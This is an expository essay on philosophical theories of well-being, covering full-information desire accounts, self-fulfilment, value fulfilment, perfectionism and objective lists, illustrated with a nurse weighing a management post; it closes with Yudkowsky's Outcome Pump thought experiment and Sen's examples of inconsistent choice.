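The same information can also affect a person's desires differently depending on how she represents it. Velleman makes this objection to Brandt's test, since requiring the information to be vivid doesn't single out one way of representing it. For example, a patient may want an operation more if he hears that nine in ten people survive it than if he hears that one in ten die. A defender can rank presentations by how well they convey what an option would really be like, which rules out slanted ones. But this doesn't settle cases like the operation, where both descriptions are accurate. In those cases, the defender should probably say that the theory gives a verdict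 only if the person would want the same thing under either description.

### What the adviser is trying to do

Even an adviser with the right traits and all the facts needs some aim in giving advice. Shemmer gives the example of John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John's wish reflects his own goals and is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. An informed self might likewise want things for the actual self that suit only the informed self's goals. Suppose the informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He may now want his actual self to convert too, and the actual self could reasonably decline.

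The natural remedy, making the adviser benevolent, is circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for them, and the theory was supposed to explain what is good for a person.

The theory can avoid circularity by having the adviser want things for the actual person's sake, which, as Barrett understands it, doesn't presuppose an idea of well-being. But like Barrett's parent, who put a grown child's character first, she might then recommend virtue when the question was about well-being. The theory would therefore need some other way to limit her advice to well-being.

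### Can one mind know many lives?

The nurse's adviser has to compare whole lives. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that no one could do this in the way the theory requires. Reading about a life isn't enough if some of what matters about it can be learned only by living it. So the adviser would have to live each life, and Sobel considers two ways of doing so.

On the serial model, the fully informed person lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But her memories of the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. Someone who remembers forty earlier romances can't find out what it is like to fall in love for the first time, and someone who remembers a life of luxury can't find out what a simple life is like for a person who has known nothing else. The order of the lives would also affect her verdict.

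On the amnesia model, the nurse's adviser forgets each life before starting the next, and all the memories return at the end. Her memories of other lives therefore don't change how she experiences each one. But she may have judged the lives differently while living each one, and she now has to combine those judgements. For example, she might have lived as a ward nurse, a manager and a teacher, and ranked the three lives differently from inside each.

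| Ranking made while living as | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse | Nursing | Managing | Teaching |
| Manager | Managing | Teaching | Nursing |
| Teacher | Teaching | Nursing | Managing |

Two of the three rankings put nursing above managing, two put managing above teaching, and two put teaching above nursing, so majority voting produces a cycle with no winner. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second doesn't help, because every life gets three points. We could ask how strongly she preferred each life, but then we need a scale that means the same thing to the nurse, the manager and the teacher. Rosati notes that Allan Gibbard, following Sidgwick, thought comparisons within one person's possible lives raise the same problem as comparisons between people.

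Rosati doubts that the fully informed adviser could have a point of view of her own. Choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves your tastes as they were. In Norlin's summary, an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so "chameleon-like" that she had no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin adds that this shows such a person is hard to imagine, but doesn't prove that she is impossible.

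Loeb raises the more practical doubts that it could take lifetimes to learn enough, and that the next piece of information might always reverse the verdict. He also thinks people keep returning to these theories because they appeal to two ideas, that a person's good must connect with what motivates her and that it must not rest on her mistakes. Loeb argues that no single theory can do justice to both. Rosati's problem illustrates this, since the more the adviser learns, the less the actual person may care what the adviser wants.

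Defenders mostly reply that the critics ask for too much. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 thesis that an adviser could know the facts about a life without taking up the point of view of the person living it. He also argued that Sobel demands more precision than we expect of even our most reliable everyday judgements. Stephen Campbell, in another thesis from that year, proposes that the adviser compare lives in pairs and use points to resolve ties and circular rankings. He accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Murphy notes that a theory that requires less information might escape the objection altogether.

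The modest version looks like the best option, but it leaves open how much information is enough. The answer matters if the nurse would want the post after a month's trial but reject it after a year's. A defender can also accept that some lives are not comparable. If some well-informed versions of the nurse favour nursing and others favour teaching, perhaps neither life is better for her. Such disagreement would be a serious problem only if it arose for most choices, and it doesn't arise for Lonnie's choice about milk.

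Sobel also suggested that an adviser used to perfect knowledge might find ordinary life so poor by comparison that she would wish her actual self dead. Railton has her imagine being in the actual person's condition, so her own standard of living shouldn't affect her advice. But he concedes in a footnote that she might be psychologically unable to set her present desires aside, and compares this to how asking people about their preferences can change them.

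### Experiences that change what a person wants

In *Becoming a Vampire*, L. A. Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. You can't know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one, so you can't compare that life with your present one before you choose. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* reconstructs Paul's general argument from two premises. The first is that you can know what an experience is like only by having it. The second is that you can't even roughly judge the value of what it is like unless you know what it is like. So you can't judge this value before you have the experience.

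Some new experiences, such as eating durian for the first time, only teach you something. Others also change your core preferences, as becoming a monk or nun might. A full-information theorist can easily answer the durian case, because the adviser has eaten durian. Paul's argument then shows that *you* can't work out what is good for you, but it leaves open whether there is a fact about it. So it answers the informational question discussed earlier and not the constitutive one.

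The question is harder when a choice changes what the person wants. Suppose a woman wants children and a career before she enters a monastery, but afterwards wants prayer and silence and is glad she chose them. A version of her who knows both lives in full still needs preferences to judge between them, and it isn't obvious whether those should be the woman's old preferences or her new ones.

Railton's best answer, in another footnote, is that a thing is good for a person at a time if it would satisfy an interest that rests on facts about her at that time. Those facts already include both her wish for children and her capacity to become someone who loves silence. The adviser weighs both, rather than automatically favouring whichever preferences come last. This matters because an addict may also be glad of what he now wants. But Railton doesn't say there how much weight each fact gets.

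### Why correct a person's wants at all?

In 2005 David Enoch asked what justifies these theorists in appealing to informed wants instead of actual ones. Sobel explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it four o'clock, you would have no such reason to improve the watch, since whatever it read would be correct. Similarly, if what is good for Lonnie is independent of his wants, it makes sense to improve his wants so that they match it. But if his wants make things good for him, these theorists need to explain why they don't take his wants as they are.

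A theorist could say that informed wants give more plausible verdicts than actual wants do. Enoch replies that this is not enough to support a theory, because we could construct many theories to fit the verdicts we already accept. He suspects that theorists who correct a person's wants are relying on a prior belief about which things are good.

Sobel finds the suspicion odd. Critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, and a theorist who wanted to rig the results would hardly choose a method whose results are so hard to predict. He thinks information matters because it gives the person a more accurate grasp of the option she is considering. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that leftover toothpaste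 doesn't spoil the first one. They take these precautions so that she responds to the ice cream itself, and they don't have to think that one flavour is best independently of her liking it.

This is a good answer, and it fits Lonnie too, since he craves milk partly because he imagines it would settle his stomach, and it wouldn't. But the answer justifies only corrections that give a person a truer picture of her options. It doesn't obviously justify making her desires consistent or removing a desire because of where it came from.

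Enoch was not satisfied and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already conceded that his argument is weaker against theorists who propose to revise our ordinary idea of value rather than describe it, and Railton and Brandt both present their theories as revisions of this kind. Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked how many different purposes correcting wants can serve in a theory.

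Railton may also have his own reply. He thinks that facts about Lonnie make clear liquids good for him, so Lonnie-Plus does track something, and there is a reason to give him full information. But then wants are no longer what makes the liquids good. All that remains of the want-based view is the claim that these facts matter because of how a person like Lonnie would respond to them.

### David and the music festival

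Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account fails for things that are good as ends. Lonnie's case is easy because clear liquids are a means to health, and we assume that he wants to be healthy. David, like Lonnie, is miserable in a foreign country. He wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music is good for David as an end. How could anyone tell from the facts about him that David-Plus, his fully informed self, would want him to go to the festival?

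If nobody could tell, Zhuang thinks that David's good would depend on an unexplained personal desire, and the account would be circular. If we could tell because David is already a fan of music, his good would depend on his present state of mind, and Zhuang thinks that it would no longer be the independent fact that Railton promised. If we could tell because David would become a fan if he were fully informed, the account gives David, who may feel nothing for music now, no reason to go.

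Railton can answer each part. There can be a fact about what David-Plus would want even if nobody else could work it out, just as there is a fact about how many coins are in a sealed jar. Railton asks only that David's good be independent of what people *believe* about it, and he says openly that a person's good depends on how the person is made. David-Plus asks what he would want if he were in David's place, so if David would stand bored in the crowd and never come to like it, David-Plus would have no reason to send him.

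Zhuang makes the important point that we find Lonnie's case obvious because we are like him. Nearly everyone wants to be healthy, so we assume without noticing that he does too. We can't make a similar assumption about David and music, so a stranger would need to know much more about David to advise him.

### Which informed version?

A person can become better informed in many ways, and these may lead her to want different things. Suppose one version of the nurse spends a year in a convent thinking about her life, and another spends it among hospital executives. Each may come to approve of the year that formed her. So we can't choose between the two processes by asking whether the nurse each one produces would endorse it, because both nurses might. Nor can we ask which process an ideally informed nurse would choose, since we would first need to know which process makes her ideally informed.

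The defender's best option is to stop the circle with a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's endorsement. Sobel's standard of accuracy can do part of this. If the executives told the nurse that managers see patients every day, and managers don't, then the executives misled her that year. For the rest, the defender can start from what the nurse now counts as thinking well and let her correct it as she goes, as people ordinarily do when making up their minds.

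The answer could also be indeterminate, because reading the same books in a different order might leave the nurse with different values. Railton saw this difficulty and offered two reasons for optimism, each depending on what he calls a big "if". First, we can often say how one new fact would change a person's wants, so we might reach A+ by many small steps, if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. Second, people whose beliefs become more alike tend to develop more similar desires, so specifying all of A+'s beliefs might largely determine his desires, if the description of A+ does specify all his beliefs.

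Even if those hopes fail, the theory still settles some cases. Every informed version of Lonnie would refuse the milk, and where several options come out equally good, Railton accepts that a person's good is plural. The theory helps least with choices like the nurse's, where a person most wants help.

The theory can also make people seem too passive. If what is good for the nurse is whatever her informed self would want, then she only has to find that out and go along with it. But she also partly decides what sort of person to be when she takes or refuses the post. If she were fully informed and still torn, asking what she would want if fully informed would not help her decide. She would have to choose, and making the choice might give her a settled preference.

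A defender can reply that a theory of what makes things good for people is not a method for making decisions. Commitments also become facts about a person. Once the nurse has committed herself to running the ward, the adviser has to take that into account, and the post may be better for her than it was before. But before she commits, there may therefore be no complete answer to which life is best for her, however much anyone knows.

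### How much of the person goes in

Lonnie-Plus mostly needs to know facts that are neither preferences nor traits, such as the state of Lonnie's body, what milk does to a dehydrated person and which drinks are available. Full-information theorists assume that the fully informed person knows such facts, so the fairest test of whether preferences and traits are enough is to add complete knowledge of the outside world and see what is still missing.

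The nurse's file leaves out a great deal, including whether she would grow to like meetings, which parts of her character she would keep if she could choose, and what she would still want after a year away from the ward. We could call all of these traits, with a separate trait for each way she would respond to each thing she might learn. Preferences and traits might then be enough to settle what is good for her, but only because "trait" would cover nearly everything about her psychology, which no questionnaire could record.

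In practice an adviser would have to rely on the experience of similar people. Railton expects people who are alike in the relevant facts to have similar interests, so the adviser could look for nurses who have already taken such posts and have much the same temperament, history and attachment to patients as this nurse. How they got on would be some evidence of what her informed self would want, and the evidence would be better the more the adviser knew about her.

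## What besides wants might make something good for a person?

Suppose the nurse's adviser somehow learns that a fully informed version of her would want the management post. She takes it, and a year later she still thinks she chose well. But she is tense and low most days, which she never was on the ward. If her informed wants settle what is good for her, her low mood counts against the post only as much as she minds it, and if she is ambitious, she may mind it very little.

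Some philosophers think a person's wants alone don't settle what is good for her, because it also has to suit what she is like. Objective list theorists also look beyond her wants, but they point to goods such as knowledge and friendship.

### Living against one's nature

In *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing* (2008), Daniel Haybron argues that people do well by fulfilling their own natures, and that authentic happiness is a large part of this. By happiness he means a person's overall emotional state, which depression affects deeply but a moment's annoyance at a fly hardly changes. Someone absorbed in sailing can be happy in this sense without being aware of feeling anything.

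People differ in what makes them happy. Haybron calls a person's characteristic pattern of emotional responses her emotional nature, and he thinks it is part of who she is. Temperament, values, character and habits of thought all shape this pattern. A person who learns to explain setbacks to herself more hopefully may therefore change part of who she is as well as her opinions.

The word "authentic" comes from L. W. Sumner, who used it for happiness that is well informed and autonomous. If the nurse were cheerful only because her colleagues hid the ward's failures from her, her happiness would not be authentic.

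Two of Haybron's characters, Henry and Claudia, live in ways that clash with their emotional natures, and he stipulates that no amount of reflection would change their preferences. He thinks such people are unusual, because reflection generally leads people to the right values. He uses the stipulation to argue that people's welfare does not depend wholly on what they think, or would think, about their lives. So the post may be bad for the nurse even though she would choose it again.

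To apply this view, the adviser would have to find out what the nurse's moods are like over weeks or months in different kinds of work. Asking what she wants might not help much, since Haybron thinks people's emotional natures don't always match their desires or values.

### Values instead of wants

Valerie Tiberius thinks that what a person values is the part of them that matters most. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, she describes valuing something as having a coordinated pattern of emotions and motives towards it and regarding it as relevant to how one's life is going. This involves much more than a passing wish for ice cream. A woman who values being a parent, for example, plans time with her child, enjoys it, is disappointed when she misses the child's ballet recital, and considers how she is doing as a parent when she judges how her life is going.

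On Tiberius's value-fulfilment theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person pursues and fulfils her values, provided that those values suit her emotionally, can be fulfilled together and seem to her to make her life go well. This means people can be wrong about their own good even when judged only by their own values. Someone with anorexia may value thinness above all else, but pursuing it conflicts with her health and could even kill her, which would prevent her from fulfilling any of her values.

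Tiberius's example of Jane shows what a list of preferences leaves out. Jane has devoted herself to writing novels, but she has no talent for it and will get only frustration from it. Writing would be at the top of her list, but it is her way of being creative and accomplishing something, and she might do both better through another art. To help her, a friend would need to know which of her values are central, how they depend on one another, how well she is fulfilling them, and which changes she is capable of making.

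Even a friend who knew all this might not find one best life for her. Teaching, medicine and baking could be about equally good for her at eighteen, but after twenty years as a lawyer she would have different options. Joe is a gay evangelical Christian whose church condemns his sexuality. Whether he would be better off in another church depends on how much romantic love matters to him, what his church means to him, and whether he could ever stop believing that living as a gay man would damn him.

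A reviewer of Tiberius's later book, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that the theory gives feelings the right role. The reviewer describes a strong-willed ascetic who lives by her principles and suppresses every feeling that conflicts with them. If feelings matter only because they can get in the way of fulfilling one's values, her life is going well. Anyone who finds that hard to believe probably thinks, like Haybron, that feelings matter in their own right. The reviewer also describes a person so depressed that she values nothing. Her life is surely going badly, but not because she is failing to fulfill her values, since she has none.

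Jason Raibley's version of the theory handles depression better. He compares a person with a paradigm, an agent who realizes her values and is steadily disposed to keep doing so. The depressed person is far from the paradigm because she has lost that disposition. Cheerfulness can also be good for someone who doesn't value it, if it keeps her able to pursue what she does value. So the adviser would need to know about the nurse's energy and confidence as well as her values.

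Robert Noggle starts from a person's desires, but in 1999 he argued that they should be corrected by appeal to her integrity rather than to what an ideal observer would want. On his view, a desire matters according to how well it fits the commitments central to who she is. A preference list might show how strongly a smoker craves a cigarette without showing that she regards the craving as alien to her.

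If a person's values can suit her badly, changing them might be good for her. In *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, Shogenji (2025) outlines a theory that bases well-being on a person's own attitudes, such as desiring and enjoying, but still offers objective guidance about value. The guidance can be objective because it can be a fact that Jane would be better off, judged by her own attitudes, if she cared about pottery instead of novels.

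But a theory on which people gain by changing their values needs some limit, because the surest way to fulfil your values is to value only what you already have. The woman whose wants shrank to fit her poverty did this. Her few values may suit her feelings and fit together, so Tiberius's conditions don't clearly exclude them. According to the reviewer, Tiberius's theory allows that even a slave's life could, under certain conditions, go well for the slave.

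### One's own nature, or human nature?

In *Well-Being and Virtue* (2007), Haybron sets out the general principle that what counts as a benefit to a person must depend on what she is like, and must not depend on what any other person or group is like. Her friendships involve other people, but whether friendship is the kind of thing that benefits her must depend on her. Rosati similarly wrote in 1996 that "the good of a creature must suit its own nature". Someone can accept this without thinking that wants are what matter, because a person's emotional dispositions and physical vitality are also part of what she is like.

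Followers of Aristotle reject part of this principle. They think friendship is good for someone mainly because having friends is characteristic of human beings. Haybron grants that this view is attractive because it explains why blindness seems a great loss to a person whatever her goals and likes.

In *Happiness for Humans*, Russell (2012) argues that a good life has to fulfil someone both as a unique individual and as a human being. On his view, a man who can't love anyone is not living a happy life, however well that life suits his psychology. If nothing in the man is suited to love, Haybron's principle makes it hard to say what he is missing. Russell's verdict seems closer to what most people believe.

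Richard Kraut agrees that the man could be living a better life, but he doesn't think this has anything to do with the man being human. Reviewing Russell's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he imagines that genetic engineers enable songbirds to appreciate the beauty of their own songs. If the change has no ill effects, the birds are better off, even though they were perfectly normal songbirds before. Kraut concludes that appreciating beauty is good for any creature that can do it, and he thinks the same of deep joy in relationships.

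The songbirds are a problem for Haybron too. An ordinary songbird, with its simple nature, and an altered one, with its richer nature, might each completely fulfil their own nature. To say that the altered bird is better off, we seem to need a measure of what is good for birds that doesn't come from either bird's nature.

*Prudential Perfectionism* keeps some of Aristotle's idea but gives less weight to the human species. It begins with a cat, for whom frisky play and catching birds are good, and its owner, for whom success at projects and valued relationships are good. The article keeps the principle that what is good for a creature is to flourish as the kind of thing it is, but proposes that the relevant kind for people is "valuer" rather than "human". This brings the Aristotelian view much closer to Tiberius's.

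### Does excellence benefit the person who has it?

Perfectionists about well-being hold that it consists at least partly in excellence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes perfectionists who explain excellence as the development of human nature from those who simply appeal to objective goods, such as achievements in art and science.

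Haybron describes a case that counts against the first kind. Angela, a 62-year-old British diplomat, is about to retire to Tuscany with her husband, where she would be near friends and closer to her grandchildren, but her government asks her to help prevent a war. She could refuse without regret, but she accepts and works for six more years. She dies five years after retiring, at the same age as she would have if she had refused. Her choice was more admirable than retiring, and she made fuller use of her abilities. Yet she seems to have given up something that would have been good for her, and she could rightly feel insulted if her colleagues acted as though she had given up nothing.

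Perfectionists could perhaps say that family life and leisure also develop human nature, so Angela would have been more fully human in Tuscany. But another of Haybron's cases makes this reply harder to defend. Frank, a successful artist, adopts Dennis, a severely disabled orphan, and caring for him leaves little time for friends, sailing, chess or playing jazz. If perfection means being admirable, Frank's life has more of it than it would otherwise have had, and the theory wrongly implies that he is better off. If perfection means exercising a wide range of human capacities, his life has less of it. The theory then plausibly implies that he is worse off, but it loses the connection between well-being and virtue that Aristotelians wanted.

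Sumner charges perfectionists with confusing well-being with excellence. Haybron thinks that most of them know the two are different but misunderstand both. On his view, well-being is about a creature's success in achieving its goals, understood broadly enough to include whatever it responds to gladly. Excellence is about doing something well or being a good example of one's kind. That is why we sympathize with people when their lives are going badly for them, but admire or disapprove of people for how well they do things. The distinction seems right, but a perfectionist could reply that excellence consists in fulfilling a creature's tendencies to grow and develop, which Haybron allows might count as goals.

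Perfectionism might still be useful for explaining why knowledge, friendship and achievement are all good for people. On this view, they are good because each exercises a central human capacity. But von Kriegstein argues in *Perfection and Success* that perfectionism yields a plausible list of goods only if its defenders use such a list at every stage to shape the theory's details. If he is right, we need some other reason to believe in the list.

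### Arneson's route to a list

*The Elements of Well-Being* gives a typical objective list: pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy. In 1989 Richard Arneson held that welfare is the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after calm and well-informed deliberation, but in the late 1990s he came to favour an objective list theory. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) describes what changed his mind.

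One of the main reasons was that people's wants can shrink to fit their circumstances. Arneson first hoped that careful deliberation would restore the desires that oppression had suppressed. But he realized that oppression might damage a person permanently, so that she would still endorse her meagre wants after thinking clearly with all the facts. A theory based on informed wants then implies that she has a good life if she gets the little she wants.

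Arneson also considered John Rawls's example of a talented man whose only desire is to count blades of grass. The man is entitled to spend his life that way. Arneson concluded that a person can have the right to run his own life without choosing what is best for him.

These cases make it hard to believe that wants settle everything, but they don't show that we need a list of goods instead. Haybron could say that the damaged woman gets what she wants while her emotional nature goes unfulfilled. He would have more difficulty if the damage had changed her emotional nature too. Someone who believes in a list can say that she lacks freedom and knowledge, which would be good for her whatever has happened to her.

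### What earns a thing its place on the list?

Sceptics of lists often ask why they include these things and not others. Some defenders answer that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, tries to improve on that answer by giving five conditions that a thing must meet to belong on a list.

1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome it, even if they didn't want it beforehand.
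3. The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Reichlin argues that close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health meet all five conditions. Revenge fails the third because the satisfaction soon fades, and he suspects that pleasure as such fails for the same reason.

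On this account, people's wants are evidence that something is good, but they don't make it good. Reichlin points out that many shy people don't want friends until someone persuades them to try friendship, and then find that it improves their lives. He takes this to show that friendship was good for them before they wanted it, because it suits humans' social nature.

Reichlin argues that health is good in itself because it meets all five conditions, but the conditions seem too broad. Most people want a comfortable income, welcome it, stay glad of it, can come to appreciate it, and miss it badly when it's gone, yet money is good only for what it buys. Reichlin would therefore need a further condition to exclude money. The fourth condition also assumes that the thing is a benefit, which the conditions were supposed to help us find out.

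Another difficulty is that the conditions mostly concern what is true of most people. Friendship could meet them all even if one contented hermit would never come to like it. Reichlin accepts that the goods on his list are not equally good for everyone. He grants that autonomy may be worth less to people who suffer when they have to make decisions, but still thinks it has some value for them.

### Goods that leave a person cold

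The hermit might ask how friendship could be good for him if he could never feel anything for it. Railton thought that what is good for someone must be able to engage him, at least if he were rational and aware, and that any other view would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers now call this the resonance constraint, the requirement that nothing is good for a person who could not care about it in any way. Rosati adds that what a person would care about under ideal conditions must also matter to her as she ordinarily is, when she thinks about it sensibly, to guard against imaginary selves who care about the wrong things.

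Some philosophers accept a stricter requirement, the endorsement constraint, on which a thing benefits a person only if she actually has some positive attitude towards it. Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a misanthrope whom other people love. Dworkin held that their love doesn't make the misanthrope's life better if he thinks it is worthless.

Arneson rejects the endorsement constraint because people can have very bad reasons for not valuing something. He imagines Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. In a second version, she and another person love each other deeply, but she has adopted a Stoic philosophy on which such attachments make life worse, so she neither endorses the relationship nor wants it. She is quite happy, but for other reasons. Arneson thinks the poem and the love are both good for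 her, though she would be even better off if she appreciated them. Reichlin doubts that the second version is possible, because someone who didn't endorse the relationship in any way couldn't really be said to love deeply. That seems right about love, but the objection doesn't apply to the poem.

Samantha is a good counterexample to the endorsement constraint but not to the resonance constraint, because she could care about her poem if she gave up her theory of art. Arneson's damaged woman, whom nothing could bring to care about freedom, is a better test of the resonance constraint, which implies that freedom would not be good for her now. Its defenders can add that her oppressors harmed her by destroying her capacity to care about freedom, since freedom was good for her while she had that capacity. This is a fair answer if she lost the capacity as an adult, but it is less convincing if she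 was born into slavery and never had the chance to develop it.

List theorists have a partial reply to the charge of alienation. Reichlin expects most people who try the goods on his list to come to value them, so few people would stay alienated for long. He admits that some might, but holds that those goods are still good.

Hybrid theorists hold that a person benefits only when she has both a worthwhile thing and the right attitude towards it. According to Kagan's *Well-being as enjoying the good* (2009), well-being consists in enjoying things that really are good. How much a person benefits depends on how good the thing is, how fully she has it and how much pleasure she takes in it. Her pleasure must be properly connected to the thing, which involves believing that the thing is good. So Samantha gets nothing from her poem, however much she enjoys the rest of her life, and the man counting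 grass gets little or nothing from his counting.

Requiring both is a problem because people can lose the attitude when they need the good most. Suppose a severely depressed man has loving friends but can't enjoy their company or even want it. Kagan's theory seems to imply that their friendship does him no good in itself until he recovers. On a looser hybrid theory, a thing can benefit someone if she cares about it in the right way *or* if it has the right kind of value regardless of her attitudes. That theory handles the depressed man's case better, but it again implies that the hermit would benefit from friends he could never care about.

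*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* offers a recent compromise, "conditional objectivism", on which a good on the list benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it after reflection. Samantha's poem is good for her because her reasons for dismissing it wouldn't hold up to much reflection. A hermit who had thought carefully about friendship and still turned it down would lose nothing by living alone. The damaged woman is a harder case. If she would reject freedom even after reflection, then on this view either freedom would do her no good or her rejection isn't rational. The second answer requires a standard of rationality that doesn't already assume freedom is good for her.

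The article recommends this compromise partly because of what Arneson's theory implies for politics. If what is good for people doesn't depend on their attitudes, governments may sometimes be justified in overriding their choices for their own good, and Arneson accepts this in principle. He still thinks governments should hold back, partly because autonomy is itself on the list of goods. But by autonomy he means pursuing goals that one has adopted after reflection, and the article objects that this makes what is good for people depend on their attitudes after all. Arneson has a reasonable answer, which is that an attitude can be part of one good on the list without being a condition on all the others. Friendship, for example, involves liking one's friends, but that doesn't make health depend on anyone's attitudes.

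### Three offers to the nurse

Suppose the nurse wants the management post for its own sake, and would still want it if she were fully informed. She is calm and cheerful with patients but tense in meetings, and this won't change. The hospital also offers her a funded doctorate in pain relief. She has a gift for research, and the doctorate would give her more knowledge, achievement and control over her days than either job. She has no interest in it, though she might come to like it. She has to choose between nursing, management and the doctorate.

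| Theory | Best for her | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Actual desire or full information | The post | She wants it, and still would if informed |
| Self-fulfilment | Probably the ward | It suits her emotional nature |
| Value fulfilment | It depends | She may want the post as a way of fulfilling some deeper value |
| Objective list | Probably the doctorate | It gives her more of several goods |
| Perfectionism | The doctorate, if perfection means developing her abilities | She would use her talents more fully |
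| Enjoying the good | The ward, unless she comes to enjoy research | She already enjoys something worthwhile there |

The value-fulfilment theorist would ask which of her values the post would fulfil. If she values a well-run ward, she might contribute just as much to it by training junior nurses, while keeping her patients. If she values being in charge, she has a better reason to take the post, but her tension in meetings suggests that this value doesn't suit her emotionally.

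The list doesn't settle the matter as easily as it appears to in the table. Caring for patients also involves knowledge, achievement and close relationships. Reichlin doesn't rank his six goods, and he says people can reasonably prioritize them differently. Arneson thinks a person can't have a satisfactory life overall without some subjective satisfaction, so if the doctorate would make her miserable, he could advise against it too.

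The resonance constraint explains why the doctorate is the hardest of the three to recommend if she would never take to it. The post is also hard to recommend if it would keep her tense for years. The ward looks best, unless she would always feel that she had wasted her chance to run something. Haybron would have to count that regret too, because it would be part of how she feels.

### How much the adviser has to find out

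If Haybron or Tiberius is right, the adviser can't say much until she knows the nurse well. She would have to watch how the nurse's moods change with her work, or talk at length with the nurse about what matters to her and why. Tiberius thinks trust and intimacy both help. A parent may care about you more than anyone else does and still give poor advice, because he sees you as the child you used to be.

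An adviser with a list of goods could start with much less information about the nurse. She could conclude that knowledge would be good for the nurse without asking whether the nurse wants it, though she would need to know whether the nurse could finish a doctorate. So a theory can add to what makes things good for people while reducing what anyone has to learn about a particular person. The reduction is smaller if the list includes satisfying the person's own important aims, as Arneson thinks it may, because the adviser then has to find out what those aims are. She also has to know the person if the goods conflict and their weights differ from one person to another.

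These differences hardly matter for people who are ill, in pain or very poor. Tiberius recommends starting from what almost everyone values, such as health, enjoyment, close family ties and security, and she thinks this gives a helper much of the guidance they need. The theories differ in practice mostly for people like the nurse, whose basic needs are met.

Knowing what the nurse is like now may not be enough either. According to *Replies to my Commentators*, Haybron argues from psychological research that people, like chameleons, change with their surroundings. If someone moves from the suburbs of Phoenix to rural Mississippi, her personality, outlook and way of life may change deeply without her intending it. If he is right, the adviser can't assume that the nurse's emotional nature would stay the same if she moved from the ward to the manager's office.

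## Why does the same wish lead to different choices in different contexts?

People choose differently in different settings even when they haven't changed. Suppose the nurse says she wants to be a manager and applies for a post in March, then turns down a post with the same title in June. Perhaps the second hospital is two hours from her home, and she never thought to mention that this would matter. Perhaps the June post is the only one available and a friend badly needs it. Or perhaps someone worded the question differently. Only the last explanation casts doubt on whether she had a settled preference.

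### What a wish leaves out

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines that your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't go in after her because you use a wheelchair. But you do have an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until the outcome you specified occurs. If you specify that a coin will land heads, you will see it land heads.

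The device doesn't understand English, so you show it a photograph of your mother to identify her. You set it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which moves her away from the centre exactly as you specified.

If you add that the building must not explode, she might instead fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new condition excludes one disaster and leaves the rest possible. You wanted her alive, but you also wanted her unhurt, not terrified, and still in touch with the people she knows. You would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog, but not the death of a bystander. You mentioned none of this because you never considered the plans it rules out. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks a finite but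 very long description would cover all the judgements you would make.

Whether the wish ends in disaster depends on how strongly the device changes the odds. Firefighters bring people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions do, so a device that only slightly raised the odds of someone being outside would probably lead to a rescue by firefighters. This is a fair objection to the story, and it also explains why ordinary wishes usually work. The normal course of events meets many of the conditions we leave unstated, and helpers who share our values meet most of the rest, as when a neighbour hears you shout for help and doesn't consider blowing up the building.

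The nurse's adviser, like the neighbour, knows without being told that the nurse doesn't want to manage a hospital that is about to close, but is more likely to misjudge conditions specific to the nurse, such as having to be home by six to give her father his dinner. The nurse can't list all of these in advance either, because she can't foresee which of her values an offer will affect. She may discover that she minds something only when an offer includes it.

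All of this is consistent with the actual-desire theory, which counts everything a person wants, whether or not she has said it. But it is a problem for anyone who treats the sentence "I want to be a manager" as a complete description of what she wants.

### The last apple in the bowl

A woman at a dinner table takes nothing rather than the last apple in the fruit bowl. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. The economist Amartya Sen used choices like hers in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) to attack a central idea of economic theory.

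Her choices break a condition called contraction consistency, which Sen had earlier labelled condition α. The condition requires that someone who chooses an option from a menu still choose it when other options are removed.

| Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Nothing, an apple | Nothing |
| Nothing, an apple, another apple | An apple |

She chooses an apple from the larger menu but rejects it on the smaller one, so no ranking of "an apple" and "nothing" can produce both choices. The two choices also violate Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that if she takes one option and rejects another, she never takes the rejected one when the first is available.

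A person who likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one might decline an apple when it is the only one left, but take one when there are two. This doesn't mean she is confused, because she likes apples just as much in both cases but can take one without being rude only when there are two.

In another of Sen's examples, the available options change what someone believes. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. Then the acquaintance offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, and you stay at home. You have learned something about your host from the second offer, and it changes what you expect tea at that house to be like.

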